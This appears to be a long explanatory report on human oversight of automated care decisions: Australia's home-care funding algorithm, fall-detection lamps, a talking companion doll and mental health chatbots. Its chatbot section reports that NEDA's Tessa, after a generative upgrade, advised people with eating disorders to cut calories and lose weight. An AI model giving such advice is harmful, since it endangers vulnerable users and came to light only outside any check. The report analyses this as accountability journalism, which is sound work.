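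WISeR's effect on patients is not yet known. Lower spending wouldn't show what that effect is, since wrongful denials also save money. Medicare could learn more by having independent physicians review a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody resubmitted or appealed. It could also compare pain, wound healing and later hospital stays among similar patients inside and outside the six states. That comparison would include harm to patients whose doctors never submitted a request because they expected a refusal.

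## Australia's home care algorithm that assessors cannot overrule

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set how much public money an older person in Australia gets for help at home. The assessor who interviewed them can't change the result, even if she thinks it is clinically wrong. UnitedHealth argues in the nH Predict lawsuit that a physician, not the prediction, ends a patient's cover, but the Australian government does not claim that a person makes the home care funding decision.

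Support at Home is a national programme that pays for services such as cleaning, personal care and therapy so that older people can keep living at home. It has eight levels of ongoing funding. On 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for help at their approved level, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

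The government health department insists that the algorithm is a set of fixed rules, not AI (HelloCare, 2025). The rules don't change with use, and the same answers always produce the same level. This makes little difference to the older person, who still depends on someone noticing when the result doesn't fit her. But it makes outside checks easier, because anyone with the full rules could recalculate a result by hand, which nobody can do with a language model.

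### What the assessor does and what the algorithms do

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) and the department's internal papers describe roughly this process:

1. An assessor interviews the older person and records the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). Where needed, she adds one or more of 11 standard clinical scales, which cover things like memory, mobility and continence.
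2. The first algorithm looks at what the person can do, then at how well her needs are already being met, and finally at "compounding factors" that make her situation more complex than that of similar people. It assigns one of the eight levels, a cheaper entry-level programme, or no ongoing help.
3. A second algorithm sets her priority category, which affects how long she waits for funding.
4. The assessor and the older person draw up a support plan.
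5. An assessment delegate, who has the legal power to approve services, issues the decision.

In the support plan, the assessor influences what the funding can buy, but not its amount or when it arrives. She recommends services and how often the person should receive them, and links them to goals such as walking to the bus stop. She picks therapies individually, but for most kinds of service she has to select the whole category, so someone who needs help with laundry is recommended every kind of domestic assistance. She can also arrange short-term case management for people whose circumstances, such as homelessness or abuse, keep them from getting care.

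Senator David Pocock asked officials what the assessors were for if they couldn't override the tool. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, the answer was that they are there to run it. Van de Sande and colleagues set out four conditions for meaningful oversight, and authority is the one most clearly missing here. The delegate's position is even stranger, because she formally makes a decision that the rules have already determined.

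Assessors do control the answers that go into the tool, and since June 2026 a delegate has been able to return a completed IAT to the assessor for amendment. This is sensible if the assessor recorded that a man walks unaided when he uses a frame. But an assessor who is convinced that the level is too low might also change a few borderline answers until it rises. This would in effect override the algorithm, and it would be worse than an open override because nobody would record the real reason and the altered answers would enter the data that the department uses to refine the algorithm.

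### How the override disappeared

A May 2025 guide told assessors they could accept or adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare, and the software had buttons for doing so. Officials told Pocock's hearing that the government had already decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, which it delivered in May 2024, a year before the guide.

Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law show how assessors learned of the change. In mid-October 2025, officials agreed on a note about overrides, which said that decisions on funding levels must follow the criteria in the new Aged Care Rules. On 31 October, the day before the launch, the department planned to publish a revised manual and phone the assessment organisations. According to its talking points, callers were to explain that an assessor who recommends ongoing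 home support must accept the level the system generates. Assessors could still use the override to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4.

Officials also prepared answers to likely questions. One began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested reply was that the algorithm was based on more than 22,000 assessments and that assessors would still use their judgement when completing the questionnaire. There would be no exception for First Nations people, though assessors could choose culturally appropriate scales for them. If asked about hardship and other individual circumstances, officials were to describe the algorithm's three layers.

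The override button stayed in the software and still prompted assessors for a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and to raise improper overrides with the assessment organisations, gently at first, as part of managing their contracts.

The talking points attributed the change to "clear legal guidance". The rules prescribe the criteria for each level, which may well explain why assessors couldn't override the result on 1 November, but not why the government wanted such rules.

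The released papers also include a review of the tool's 2023 trial data by the consultancy Taylor Fry. The reviewers mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would operate alongside funding assessments rather than determine funding directly. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before it affected anyone's funding. They treated the department's option of keeping a human decision-maker as an important consideration. Their scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to replace one, so the review does not support removing the override.

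### The argument for treating everyone alike

The government's main argument is fairness. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the department says that aged care funding is limited and that a standard method allocates it consistently and equitably. People with similar needs should get similar help, whichever assessor they see.

This argument is serious because assessors differ in how generous they are, and some families are better at pleading their case. If assessors could override the result, a man with an articulate daughter might get a higher level than an equally frail neighbour who lives alone. Most overrides would presumably be upwards, because few people complain about receiving too much help. If the budget is fixed, someone the assessor never meets then gets less help or waits longer.

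But more consistent decisions can be less accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people all need level 5, and the algorithm gives level 5 to 90 of them and level 4 to the other ten. One assessor never overrides it. Another, assessing the same people, corrects eight of the ten mistakes but wrongly raises five of the 90 to level 6. The second assessor leaves seven people at the wrong level instead of ten, so her clients do better on the whole, although she makes the system less consistent and more expensive. Whether an override is worth having depends on how often the algorithm is wrong and how well assessors can spot its mistakes.

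The algorithm also makes only part of the process consistent. It treats identical answers the same way, but different assessors may record different answers for the same person, and removing the override doesn't change that. If the rules underrate people with a particular illness, they underrate all of them, which is consistent but unfair. Such a mistake is at least easier to correct than the habits of many individual assessors, if somebody notices it.

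Recent underspending weakens the argument from scarcity. HeadTopics reports that the MP Rebekha Sharkie told Parliament the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. She cited figures from Ageing Australia, an industry body, which suggested that providers could have served another 30,000 people. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, says the underspend occurred because providers expanded more slowly than expected. If he is right, raising one person's priority still pushes others back in the queue because there aren't enough staff, but if Ageing Australia is right, the government could have afforded many corrections without taking help away from anyone else.

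The department also cites the roughly 22,000 live trials of the IAT questions it ran in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. Even samples this large can't show that the algorithm suits people's needs unless someone has compared its results with an independent judgement of those needs. The 2024–25 assessments also came after the government decided to remove the override, so they can't have been the reason for that decision.

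They may still be useful. If assessors were free to adjust results in that period, as the May 2025 guide suggests, the department should have a record of how often they did so, in which direction and for what kinds of people. That record would show which kinds of cases to examine, though it wouldn't prove whether the assessors or the algorithm were right.

### The evidence that the tool gets people wrong

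One family complained to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, after learning that their mother would wait ten to eleven months for help. She had a progressive neurological illness and substantial needs, according to Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). This single case can't show how often such things happen, but it illustrates a risk of basing support on needs at one point in time. If an illness is progressing quickly, a level of support that is right on the day of the assessment may be far too low ten months later. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr raised the case of a person with motor neurone disease, which also gets steadily worse.

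Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026) reports that Ageing Australia has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results. That would be a tiny share of the assessments done in a year, but it can't be used to estimate the error rate because nobody checked a random sample for errors. Ageing Australia also represents providers, who earn more when their clients have larger budgets.

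Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for review have risen nearly sixfold. This could mean the algorithm makes more mistakes than the old system. But some increase was likely even if it makes fewer, because disagreements that an assessor could once have settled now have to go to review.

Another objection is technical. Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* explains that errors can compound when the tool combines its 11 scales, which researchers validated separately. If each scale independently gave a misleading score 5% of the time, someone who completed all 11 would have a 43% chance (1 − 0.95¹¹) of getting at least one misleading score.

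That overstates the problem for most people, because assessors use only the scales that seem relevant. With three scales the figure is 14%, and one misleading score won't always change the funding level. But using fewer scales also produces less data. Taylor Fry found that the urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression scales were each completed by fewer than 3% of people in the 2023 trial, or at most about 660 people per scale. It is hard to learn from so few people how incontinence combines with, say, dementia and living alone, though the later assessments should have helped.

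In the *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026), the Inspector-General of Aged Care, who monitors the whole system, lists flaws in the IAT among the features of the programme that too often speed up older people's decline. The others include long waits, higher prices and the design of co-payments, so the submission doesn't show how much of the harm comes from the algorithm.

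### What the Ombudsman found

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a 104-page report on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. In his view, a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent, and both qualities are central to the government's case for it. He also wrote that the department had misunderstood important parts of its own legal rules and perhaps still does, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

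He criticises the testing because the trials and consultations that the department cited involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* adds that government statements gave the impression that these trials and consultations covered the current model, on which there had been no meaningful consultation.

Anderson also found that public information didn't adequately explain how the tool turns answers into results, and called it a "technological black box". A year earlier an official had written to colleagues that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions are right in a sense, because an expert could follow the algorithm's rules and equations, but the Aged Care Rules set out only the first two layers and omit the equations for the third.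 The department published more information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

Australia had a similar problem earlier with Robodebt, an automated government scheme that miscalculated people's debts and led to a royal commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry. Anderson found that the department had not followed two of the commission's recommendations. The first was to explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules and algorithms behind them, and give people a way to seek review. The second was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions.

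Some of his findings are also relevant to whether assessors would use an override well. The department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications they needed, or made sure that assessment organisations met the quality controls in their contracts. An assessor without the right training may record poor answers and also make poor corrections. This is a reason to check qualifications before restoring the power to override, and perhaps to give it to the delegate rather than to every assessor.

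Anderson proposes something close to this. One of his ten recommendations is to change the law so that a delegate could substitute her own decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. He also wants an independent clinical evaluation of the algorithm, clearer explanations of how to seek review, and stronger audits. The department only "noted" the recommendation on substitution and pointed to a narrower way of escalating complex cases.

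The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or count how many people received a wrong one. According to Orange City Life, Anderson said many outcomes were inappropriate, but he had no measured error rate and was presumably relying on complaints. His report is strong evidence that the department took the decision away from humans without adequate safeguards, but it does not establish whether the algorithm does better or worse than human assessors.

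### Parliament and the reviews due in 2027

Politicians had been pressing for an override for months. In February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in Parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). In June the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review of the tool, but its scope did not include human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*).

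The opposition, the Greens and Pocock then sponsored a bill to let qualified assessors overturn a result that understated someone's needs or priority. The Senate passed it, although the government voted against it. Around the same time, Rae promised a new layer of human oversight for contested decisions, though the government would design it (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee a human review.

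In November a Senate committee published an interim report on Support at Home with 19 recommendations. It called for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms during assessment, which senators from across the political spectrum supported. The committee was also concerned about a new priority mechanism for people with complex needs, which critics consider too inflexible, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*.

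According to figures presented to the inquiry, more than 6,400 older people had died while waiting for their funding. Many of them would have died anyway, and the algorithm isn't the main reason for the queue. An override can change who gets help first without adding any carers. Still, a wrong priority category matters more when the wait is so long that some people die before their funding arrives.

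The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the algorithms set funding levels and priorities, and plans to publish the results in the first half of 2027.

The independent review could settle much of the argument with a measurement Anderson didn't make. Two experienced clinicians could separately assess a random sample of older people without seeing the algorithm's result. Differences between their assessments would show how inconsistent human judgement is, and cases where both disagreed with the algorithm in the same direction would show where it is probably wrong. If the clinicians differed from each other more than they differed from the algorithm, the government's case would be much stronger.

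### Override, escalation and appeal

Someone who gets the wrong level could have it corrected in three ways:

| Route | Position in late 2026 | Speed | Burden on the older person | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assessor or delegate overrides the result | Not allowed for ongoing home support | Fastest, since the correction comes before the decision | Almost none | Lowest, unless the department audits overrides |
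| The assessor escalates the case to the department | Exceptional-circumstances route due in January 2027 | Slower, and dependent on how many staff handle the cases | Small, if the assessor does the paperwork | Higher, because one team decides, but assessors may differ in what they refer |
| The older person appeals | Available, with a written request due within 28 days of the decision notice | Slowest, since it starts only after the decision | Heavy | High among those who appeal, but many people won't |

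The appeal process leaves most of the work to the people least able to do it. A person with dementia may not realise that her level is too low, and without the full rules she can't identify where the calculation went wrong. A registered supporter, often a relative, can make the request for her, but not everyone has one. The same rules presumably also bind the official who reconsiders the decision. If so, an appeal can correct wrong answers in the questionnaire but can't change the result when the formula handles correct answers badly.

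A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of route might matter. Suppose the algorithm sets too low a level for 50 of every 1,000 people, and assessors recognise 30 of these mistakes. If assessors could override the algorithm, they could correct all 30 before the person received a decision. If they had to escalate instead, they might refer only half, because each referral takes time. If the department agreed with two-thirds of those, ten people would get a higher level. If older people appealed as often as Medicare Advantage members and their doctors, who contest 11.5% of denials, about six of the 50 would appeal and fewer would win. Only the 11.5% is a real figure, but each extra step is likely to leave some mistakes uncorrected in practice too.

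If every disputed case is escalated to one team, that team could treat similar people alike and would notice if the same illness kept coming up. But Anderson doubts that the escalation procedure announced in July is sufficient, and a route limited to exceptional circumstances wouldn't help someone in ordinary circumstances who was given the wrong level.

An override needn't be as inconsistent as the government fears. The software already asks for a reason, and the department has a plan for monitoring how assessors use the button. The department could compare how often different delegates raise people's levels and have a clinician recheck a sample, including cases where the delegate changed nothing. It would also learn from the recorded reasons where its algorithm fails. It now has to infer this from complaints, and Anderson found that it doesn't use them well enough.

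The department could also let an override take effect immediately and check it afterwards. If the delegate was too generous, the government pays a few months of extra funding and can lower the level later, whereas a woman with a progressive illness who goes without help for those months may lose the chance to stay at home.

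## Fall sensors and companion robots in eldercare

A fall sensor in a care home only alerts a care worker, who decides how to respond. She can ignore an alert she thinks is false, whereas Australia's assessors have to accept their algorithm's result. But she may face this choice several times in a shift, often while helping someone else, and if she ignores a real alert, a resident who has fallen stays on the floor.

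According to *Robots in Nursing Homes*, 66–75% of falls in nursing homes happen in the resident's own room, where there may be nobody to see them. *Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria*, by Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues, cites a British review that found about 20% of older people who fall spend more than an hour on the floor. These "long lies" can cause dehydration, pressure injuries and a dangerous breakdown of muscle.

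### From a fall to a person in the room

Care homes mainly use cameras, radar or microphones to monitor residents. Software checks camera images for falls, while radar tracks a person's position, posture and movement without taking a picture. Infor.pl's *AI aniołem stróżem seniora* points out that staff can learn more about what happened from a camera, but that it is more intrusive, especially in a bathroom, and that a device sold as camera-free may still contain microphones. Al-Ittihad's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يعزز الطمأنينة ويقلص المخاطر في دور الرعاية* describes acoustic units in Dorset, in southern England, that sit on the bedroom wall and pick up coughing, choking, restlessness and attempts to get out of bed.

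The Nobi lamp, a ceiling light with a built-in camera, handles a fall like this, according to Lancaster University's *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third* and Lancaster University's *Functionalities of the Nobi device*:

1. The lamp detects a fall and asks the resident aloud whether she is all right.
2. If she calls for help or doesn't answer, it alerts the care team. Everyone logged in to the app for that shift gets the alert on their phone.
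3. Staff can talk to her through the app and, if her privacy settings allow it, see an image of the fall.
4. A care worker goes to the room and closes the alert.
5. The lamp stops looking for falls in that room for 15 minutes, unless staff choose a longer pause, so that it doesn't keep sending alerts while they help her.

Staff have been able to close an alert from anywhere, so someone could dismiss it without seeing the resident. Nobi planned to let homes require a worker to be in the room to close an alert, and aimed to introduce this in early 2026. The pause in alerts is a smaller risk. If the care worker leaves after five minutes and the resident falls again, the lamp may not alert anyone for another ten minutes.

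### What the lamps achieved in Lancashire

The local NHS board paid for about 800 of these lamps in some 80 homes with many falls or emergency calls. Each home put them in about a fifth of its bedrooms, for the residents its manager thought most likely to fall. For the first few weeks the lamps recorded falls without alerting anyone, which gave Capstick and colleagues a baseline. They had data on 840 residents.

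Staff took an average of 11 minutes to reach a resident during the baseline period and 3 minutes once the alerts were on. This drop is the most convincing result, because before the alerts staff would have learned of many falls only from a call bell or a routine check. But the average includes some very long waits, and the longest after the alerts began was 362 minutes, about six hours.

Falls also dropped by 32%, from 1.85 to 1.28 per resident per month after adjustment for the date and the resident. The lamps could plausibly prevent falls because they light up when someone gets out of bed at night and can alert staff when a high-risk resident sits on the edge of the bed. Staff can also look at the images to find out why someone fell. One man kept tripping over a suitcase that he took out of his wardrobe and forgot about, so the manager asked his family to take it away.

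But the baseline figure of 22 falls per resident a year is surprisingly high, compared with an average of 1.7 in nursing homes generally. The lamps were in the rooms of people who fall often, and they record falls that staff never hear about. Some of the recorded falls were probably false alarms. At Kendal Care Home, the lamp reported a fall when a man with Parkinson's disease was kneeling to look under his bed.

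The lamps may have counted fewer false falls once alerts were on, which could make the drop in falls look larger than it was. Staff then had a reason to pause the lamp while they or the cleaners were in the room, which would prevent some false falls from being counted. The 15-minute pause would also remove repeats. Capstick and colleagues partly addressed this by counting only whether a resident had any fall on a given day, and the odds were still 33% lower. They acknowledge that a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effect of other changes in the homes.

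For ambulance calls, the study did have a comparison group of 371 homes without lamps. Calls fell by 23% in the homes with lamps, and calls that led to a hospital trip fell by 24%. However, some of the drop seems to have come just before the lamps went live. The researchers suggest that staff training had already begun to help. The homes may also have been chosen after an unusually bad period and would have improved anyway. The researchers conclude that the lamps very likely prevent ambulance calls but that their results don't prove it.

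### What other evaluations found

Results from elsewhere are mixed. Falls dropped by 49.2% across six homes in Dorset's acoustic monitoring pilot (BCP Council, *acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction*). Capstick and colleagues criticise reports on this technology for not accounting for trends over time or differences between residents. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a systematic review, concludes that the evidence doesn't confirm that detection systems reduce falls or injuries. In a hospital study of AI video monitoring, 6 of 17 falls with the system caused a significant injury, compared with 4 of 20 without it (*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention*). Those numbers are too small to show harm or benefit.

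Homes can also prevent falls without sensors. ARC East Midlands' *Reducing falls in care homes* reports that the Action Falls programme, which trains staff and gives them a checklist of each resident's risks, cut falls by 43% in a randomised trial. That is a larger reduction than the lamps achieved, and it comes from a stronger type of study, although the residents were different. A home that can't afford both should probably start with the training.

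### Why most alerts can be false

In a hypothetical home, 60 residents have a total of 90 falls a year. The home's sensors detect 95% of falls and give one false alarm per resident per week, which sounds tolerable.

- Real alerts: 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 a year
- False alarms: 60 × 52 = 3,120 a year
- Share of alerts that are real: 85.5 / (85.5 + 3,120) = 2.7%

Staff would get about nine alerts a day, but only about one every four days would be for a real fall. Most alerts would be false because falls are rare compared with the number of hours in which a sensor can make a mistake.

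The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how often the people being monitored fall. *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* tested a camera system on people with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions over 267 days of recording. The system gave about 1.2 false alarms per week of recording, slightly more than in the invented home, but 45% of its alerts were real because these people fell nearly twice a week.

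The system detected only 39 of their 74 falls, but staff reported just 21. Laboratory results can look much better. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* lists a wearable prototype that was 100% accurate when seven people acted out falls and other movements.

### What false alarms do to staff

If each false alarm took two minutes to check, staff in the hypothetical home would spend only about 17 minutes a day on them. The interruptions are harder to cope with. A care worker helping one resident off the toilet has to decide whether to leave that resident to check on another. If the worker assumes the alert is false, she will be right 97% of the time, so she learns from experience to keep ignoring alerts. This is the reverse of automation bias, because she trusts the system too little when an alert is real.

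In 2023 the NHS board tried cheaper radar sensors in the Lancashire homes, and staff reported so many false fall alerts that they became less responsive to them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The Nobi lamps also gave some false alerts, for example when a resident moved an arm or leg over the side of the bed. Some staff reported missed falls too, which the researchers think may have been due to unreliable Wi-Fi.

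The table shows what different remedies would do in the invented home. The effects of each remedy are also invented.

| Change | Real alerts a year | False alarms a year | Share real | Falls without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 3,120 | 2.7% | 4.5 |
| Detect every fall | 90 | 3,120 | 2.8% | 0 |
| Raise the threshold: detect 80% of falls, with a quarter of the false alarms | 72 | 780 | 8.5% | 18 |
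| Add a second check that removes 90% of false alarms and 2% of real ones | about 84 | 312 | 21% | about 6 |
| Monitor only the 12 residents who have half the falls | about 43 | 624 | 6.4% | about 47 |

Better detection barely changes the share of alerts that are real. With a higher threshold, the sensors miss more falls, but residents may still be safer. Staff who ignored a third of alerts from the original system would respond to 57 falls a year, compared with 72 if the higher threshold led them to answer every alert.

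The most promising remedy seems to be a second check, such as the lamp's spoken question, a glance at an image, or more software. *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities* proposes combining a language model with fixed rules to filter alerts. But a person who has fainted can't answer a question, and if a filter wrongly removes an alert, nobody sees it to catch the mistake. A home could limit this risk by having someone review a sample of the removed alerts each week.

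These remedies help only if someone is free to go to the resident. In Lancashire, the NHS board and Nobi met every month to review homes where staff took more than ten minutes to respond, and offered them training and support. Slow responses may also mean that a home has too few staff at night, which training won't fix.

### A talking doll that calls for help

Unlike sensors, companion robots also provide company. Hyodol is a soft doll from South Korea designed to resemble a grandchild. Its maker says about 14,500 are in use there (Malay Mail, 2026). Local authorities give such devices to older people who live alone, partly because of "lonely deaths", in which nobody finds the body for a long time. The country recorded more than 3,920 of these deaths in 2024, according to Arab News' *In aging South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly*.

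The doll chats using ChatGPT and scripted lines, and it responds to being stroked or held. It also plays quiz games and reminds people about meals and medicines. After a medicine reminder, it asks the user to hold its hand to confirm taking the pill (*Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot*). A care worker can't tell from this whether the user took the pill, only that someone held the doll's hand.

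Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025) reports that the doll notifies relatives if its sensors detect an emergency and serves as a first line of defence for busy care workers. Aju Daily reported in 2023 that the doll notified the company's control centre after 24 hours without movement. This could prevent a body from lying undiscovered for weeks, but it is far too slow for a fall. A woman who broke her hip and couldn't call out might wait a day before anyone received an alert, compared with an average of three minutes in the Lancashire homes. A shorter limit would produce more false alarms, such as when she stayed overnight with her daughter.

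Care workers in Seoul's Guro district told the news site Rest of World that the robot dolls were their eyes and ears, but that maintaining them had increased their workload (Slap My Bot's *Bury me with my Hyodol*). The workers thought the comfort the dolls gave was worth the extra effort.

### Whether the devices replace people

Supporters argue that machines can take over watching and small talk, which leaves staff more time for care that needs a person. Some evidence supports this. In Dorset, two-thirds of the homes cut their scheduled night checks, and half reported that residents slept better (Blackmore Vale). Kim Young-bun, a 79-year-old Hyodol user, said she had nobody to talk to all day before she had the doll. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* cites studies that link the doll to less depression and better use of medicines.

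Critics worry that devices will replace human care. The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) reports a concern that relatives may visit less if they feel a device is looking after their parents. Staff at Kendal still make their night rounds because, as their manager pointed out, the lamp can't detect whether a resident is clean, dry, warm and comfortable.

Whether the devices replace people probably depends on who controls the savings. In a separate Lancashire project, six residents had one-to-one care, in which a worker stays with a single person. Their overnight one-to-one care was reduced after lamps were installed, saving an average of £77,882 a year per resident. Some residents may have been glad not to have a stranger in the room all night, but savings this large give whoever pays for the care a strong reason to see the lamp as sufficient. At another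 provider, a reviewer recommended adjusting three residents' support, but the provider disagreed and the residents kept it. In the main evaluation, 89% of managers had not reduced one-to-one monitoring. One home tried going without it for a resident, who wandered out of the bedroom and fell.

Homes could settle much of this argument by measuring how many minutes staff spend with each resident before and after a device arrives. Nobi has been planning staff badges that would record this time and which worker gave the care. Some staff at Kendal were already uneasy about a camera in the rooms where they work. The manager had reassured them that the lamp was not there to monitor them, but the badges would make that reassurance harder to give.

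The objection about deception applies mainly to the dolls. A user who knows that a Hyodol doll is a machine can enjoy hearing it say "I love you" without being misled. Someone with dementia may believe it is a child, and might refuse to go out because she doesn't want to leave it alone. The doll would still comfort her, so a blanket ban seems too strict. But a care worker should visit often enough to notice if the doll has started to distress her or keep her at home.

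### Who consents and who can switch it off

Residents with Nobi fall sensors can choose whether staff see a full image of a fall, a stick figure or nothing, and the choice affects their care. One home switched a resident to full images with consent and discovered that seizures were causing her falls. Her doctor then changed her medication. A stick figure might not have shown the seizures. Still, a resident may reasonably accept a greater risk to avoid having a camera in her bedroom.

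In England, the Mental Capacity Act requires staff to assume that a resident can decide for herself unless someone establishes that she can't. An unwise choice does not prove that she can't. If she lacks capacity, whoever decides for her must act in her best interests and consider less restrictive options. Being family does not entitle her daughter to consent for her. The daughter needs legal authority, such as a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare.

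In practice, staff control the lamp. They configure its alerts and can pause it while they are in the room. A resident who wants it off has to ask them, which is difficult for someone who can't speak clearly or has forgotten what the lamp does. Homes should therefore ask residents again from time to time whether they want it on, and make sure someone on every shift can switch off its camera without waiting for a manager.

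People with dementia sometimes refuse a device without saying so. In an Australian hospital trial described by Lancaster University, 153 patients dropped out while the wards were using a wearable fall sensor, most of them because they became agitated and pulled it apart. A resident can't pull apart a sensor in a ceiling lamp, so staff have to watch for other signs that she objects, such as covering her face or refusing to undress. A Hyodol user can refuse more easily by putting the doll in a cupboard, although the control centre may call a day later to ask why it hasn't moved.

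## Chatbots for mental health and wellness

A fall sensor alerts a care worker, but a chatbot usually gives users answers that no professional has seen. Users must then judge those answers alone, perhaps while depressed or frightened. In the United States, whether anyone else must check the answers depends largely on whether the company offers the chatbot as treatment or as a wellness product.

### How a scripted chatbot came to give dieting advice

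The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, ran a helpline for more than 20 years. In March 2023 its chief executive, Liz Thompson, told the helpline's volunteers that NEDA would move towards Tessa, a chatbot she described as moderated and fully automated. She later said that closing the helpline and using Tessa were separate decisions.

The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft helped lead the team that built Tessa, a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders. The team wrote all of their version's answers in advance, so an expert could read everything it might tell a user. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), this changed in 2022, when Cass, the company that operated Tessa, upgraded its systems to include a generative model that could compose new answers. After that, reading the prewritten answers was no longer enough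 to know what Tessa would tell users.

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, in May 2023. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and it soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA at first dismissed her account in a statement that it then deleted, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*. It took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent screenshots.

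The advice was dangerous here because of who was likely to read it, though it would be unremarkable in a weight-loss app. Many of those readers might have welcomed it instead of reporting it. Maxwell recognised the problem because she knew the illness and worked in the field.

NEDA had received an earlier warning in October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders charity, took screenshots of Tessa steering her away from "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, says this wording came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team never wrote it. Rauws also says NEDA reported a bad answer from the generative feature early in 2023, but Thompson doesn't know which incident he means. Rauws says NEDA's contract covered the upgrade, while Thompson says nobody told NEDA about it and that NEDA would have refused it.

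Rauws's account implies that NEDA had months to realise Tessa was composing its own answers, while Thompson's implies that NEDA didn't know what kind of system it was offering vulnerable people. Either way, the dieting advice was discovered only because an outsider happened to test the chatbot. NEDA or Cass could have tested Tessa after every update with a fixed set of questions, including some about losing weight. This would very probably have exposed the problem, since Maxwell found it within a short conversation.

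### What the staff did in the Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire supervised their chatbot, Therabot, much more closely. They have been developing it since 2019, and trained it on dialogues that experts wrote to simulate cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau describe a trial of 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot on their phones and put the other 104 on a waiting list for eight weeks. The app prompted its users every day for the first four weeks, then let them start conversations when they chose.

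Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that Therabot users had average reductions of 51% in symptoms of depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These figures overstate Therabot's effect, because people on the waiting list also improved. After four weeks, scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points without it, a difference of 3.5 points, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Some of that difference could reflect hope or disappointment, since participants rated their own symptoms and knew whether they had the app.

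Nobody in the trial was assigned to a human therapist, so it can't confirm senior author Nicholas Jacobson's comparison of the results to the best outpatient therapy. The trial does show that people will use such a tool, since participants spent about six hours on it and sent an average of 260 messages.

During the Therabot trial, staff reviewed conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. When users mentioned suicide, Therabot showed them a button to call emergency services or a crisis line.

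Staff corrected Therabot only 13 times in roughly 26,000 exchanges. In tests of an earlier version, more than 90% of replies followed good therapeutic practice. If even 1% of replies in the trial fell short, that would be about 260. The low number of corrections could mean either that the model had become very reliable by then, or that staff missed some lapses or let minor ones pass. The trial also had no group that used Therabot without supervision, so its safety record applies only to the chatbot with staff supervision.

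### Whether the monitoring could be afforded

Jacobson says that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Suppose one service had 1,600 users who behaved like those in the trial for eight weeks. The times per task below are invented.

| Work | Amount over eight weeks | Staff hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Read every message and reply | 416,000 exchanges at 10 seconds each | about 144 |
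| Contact users about safety or a bad reply | about 420 contacts at 30 minutes each | about 26 |
| For comparison, give everyone weekly therapy | 12,800 one-hour sessions | 1,600 |

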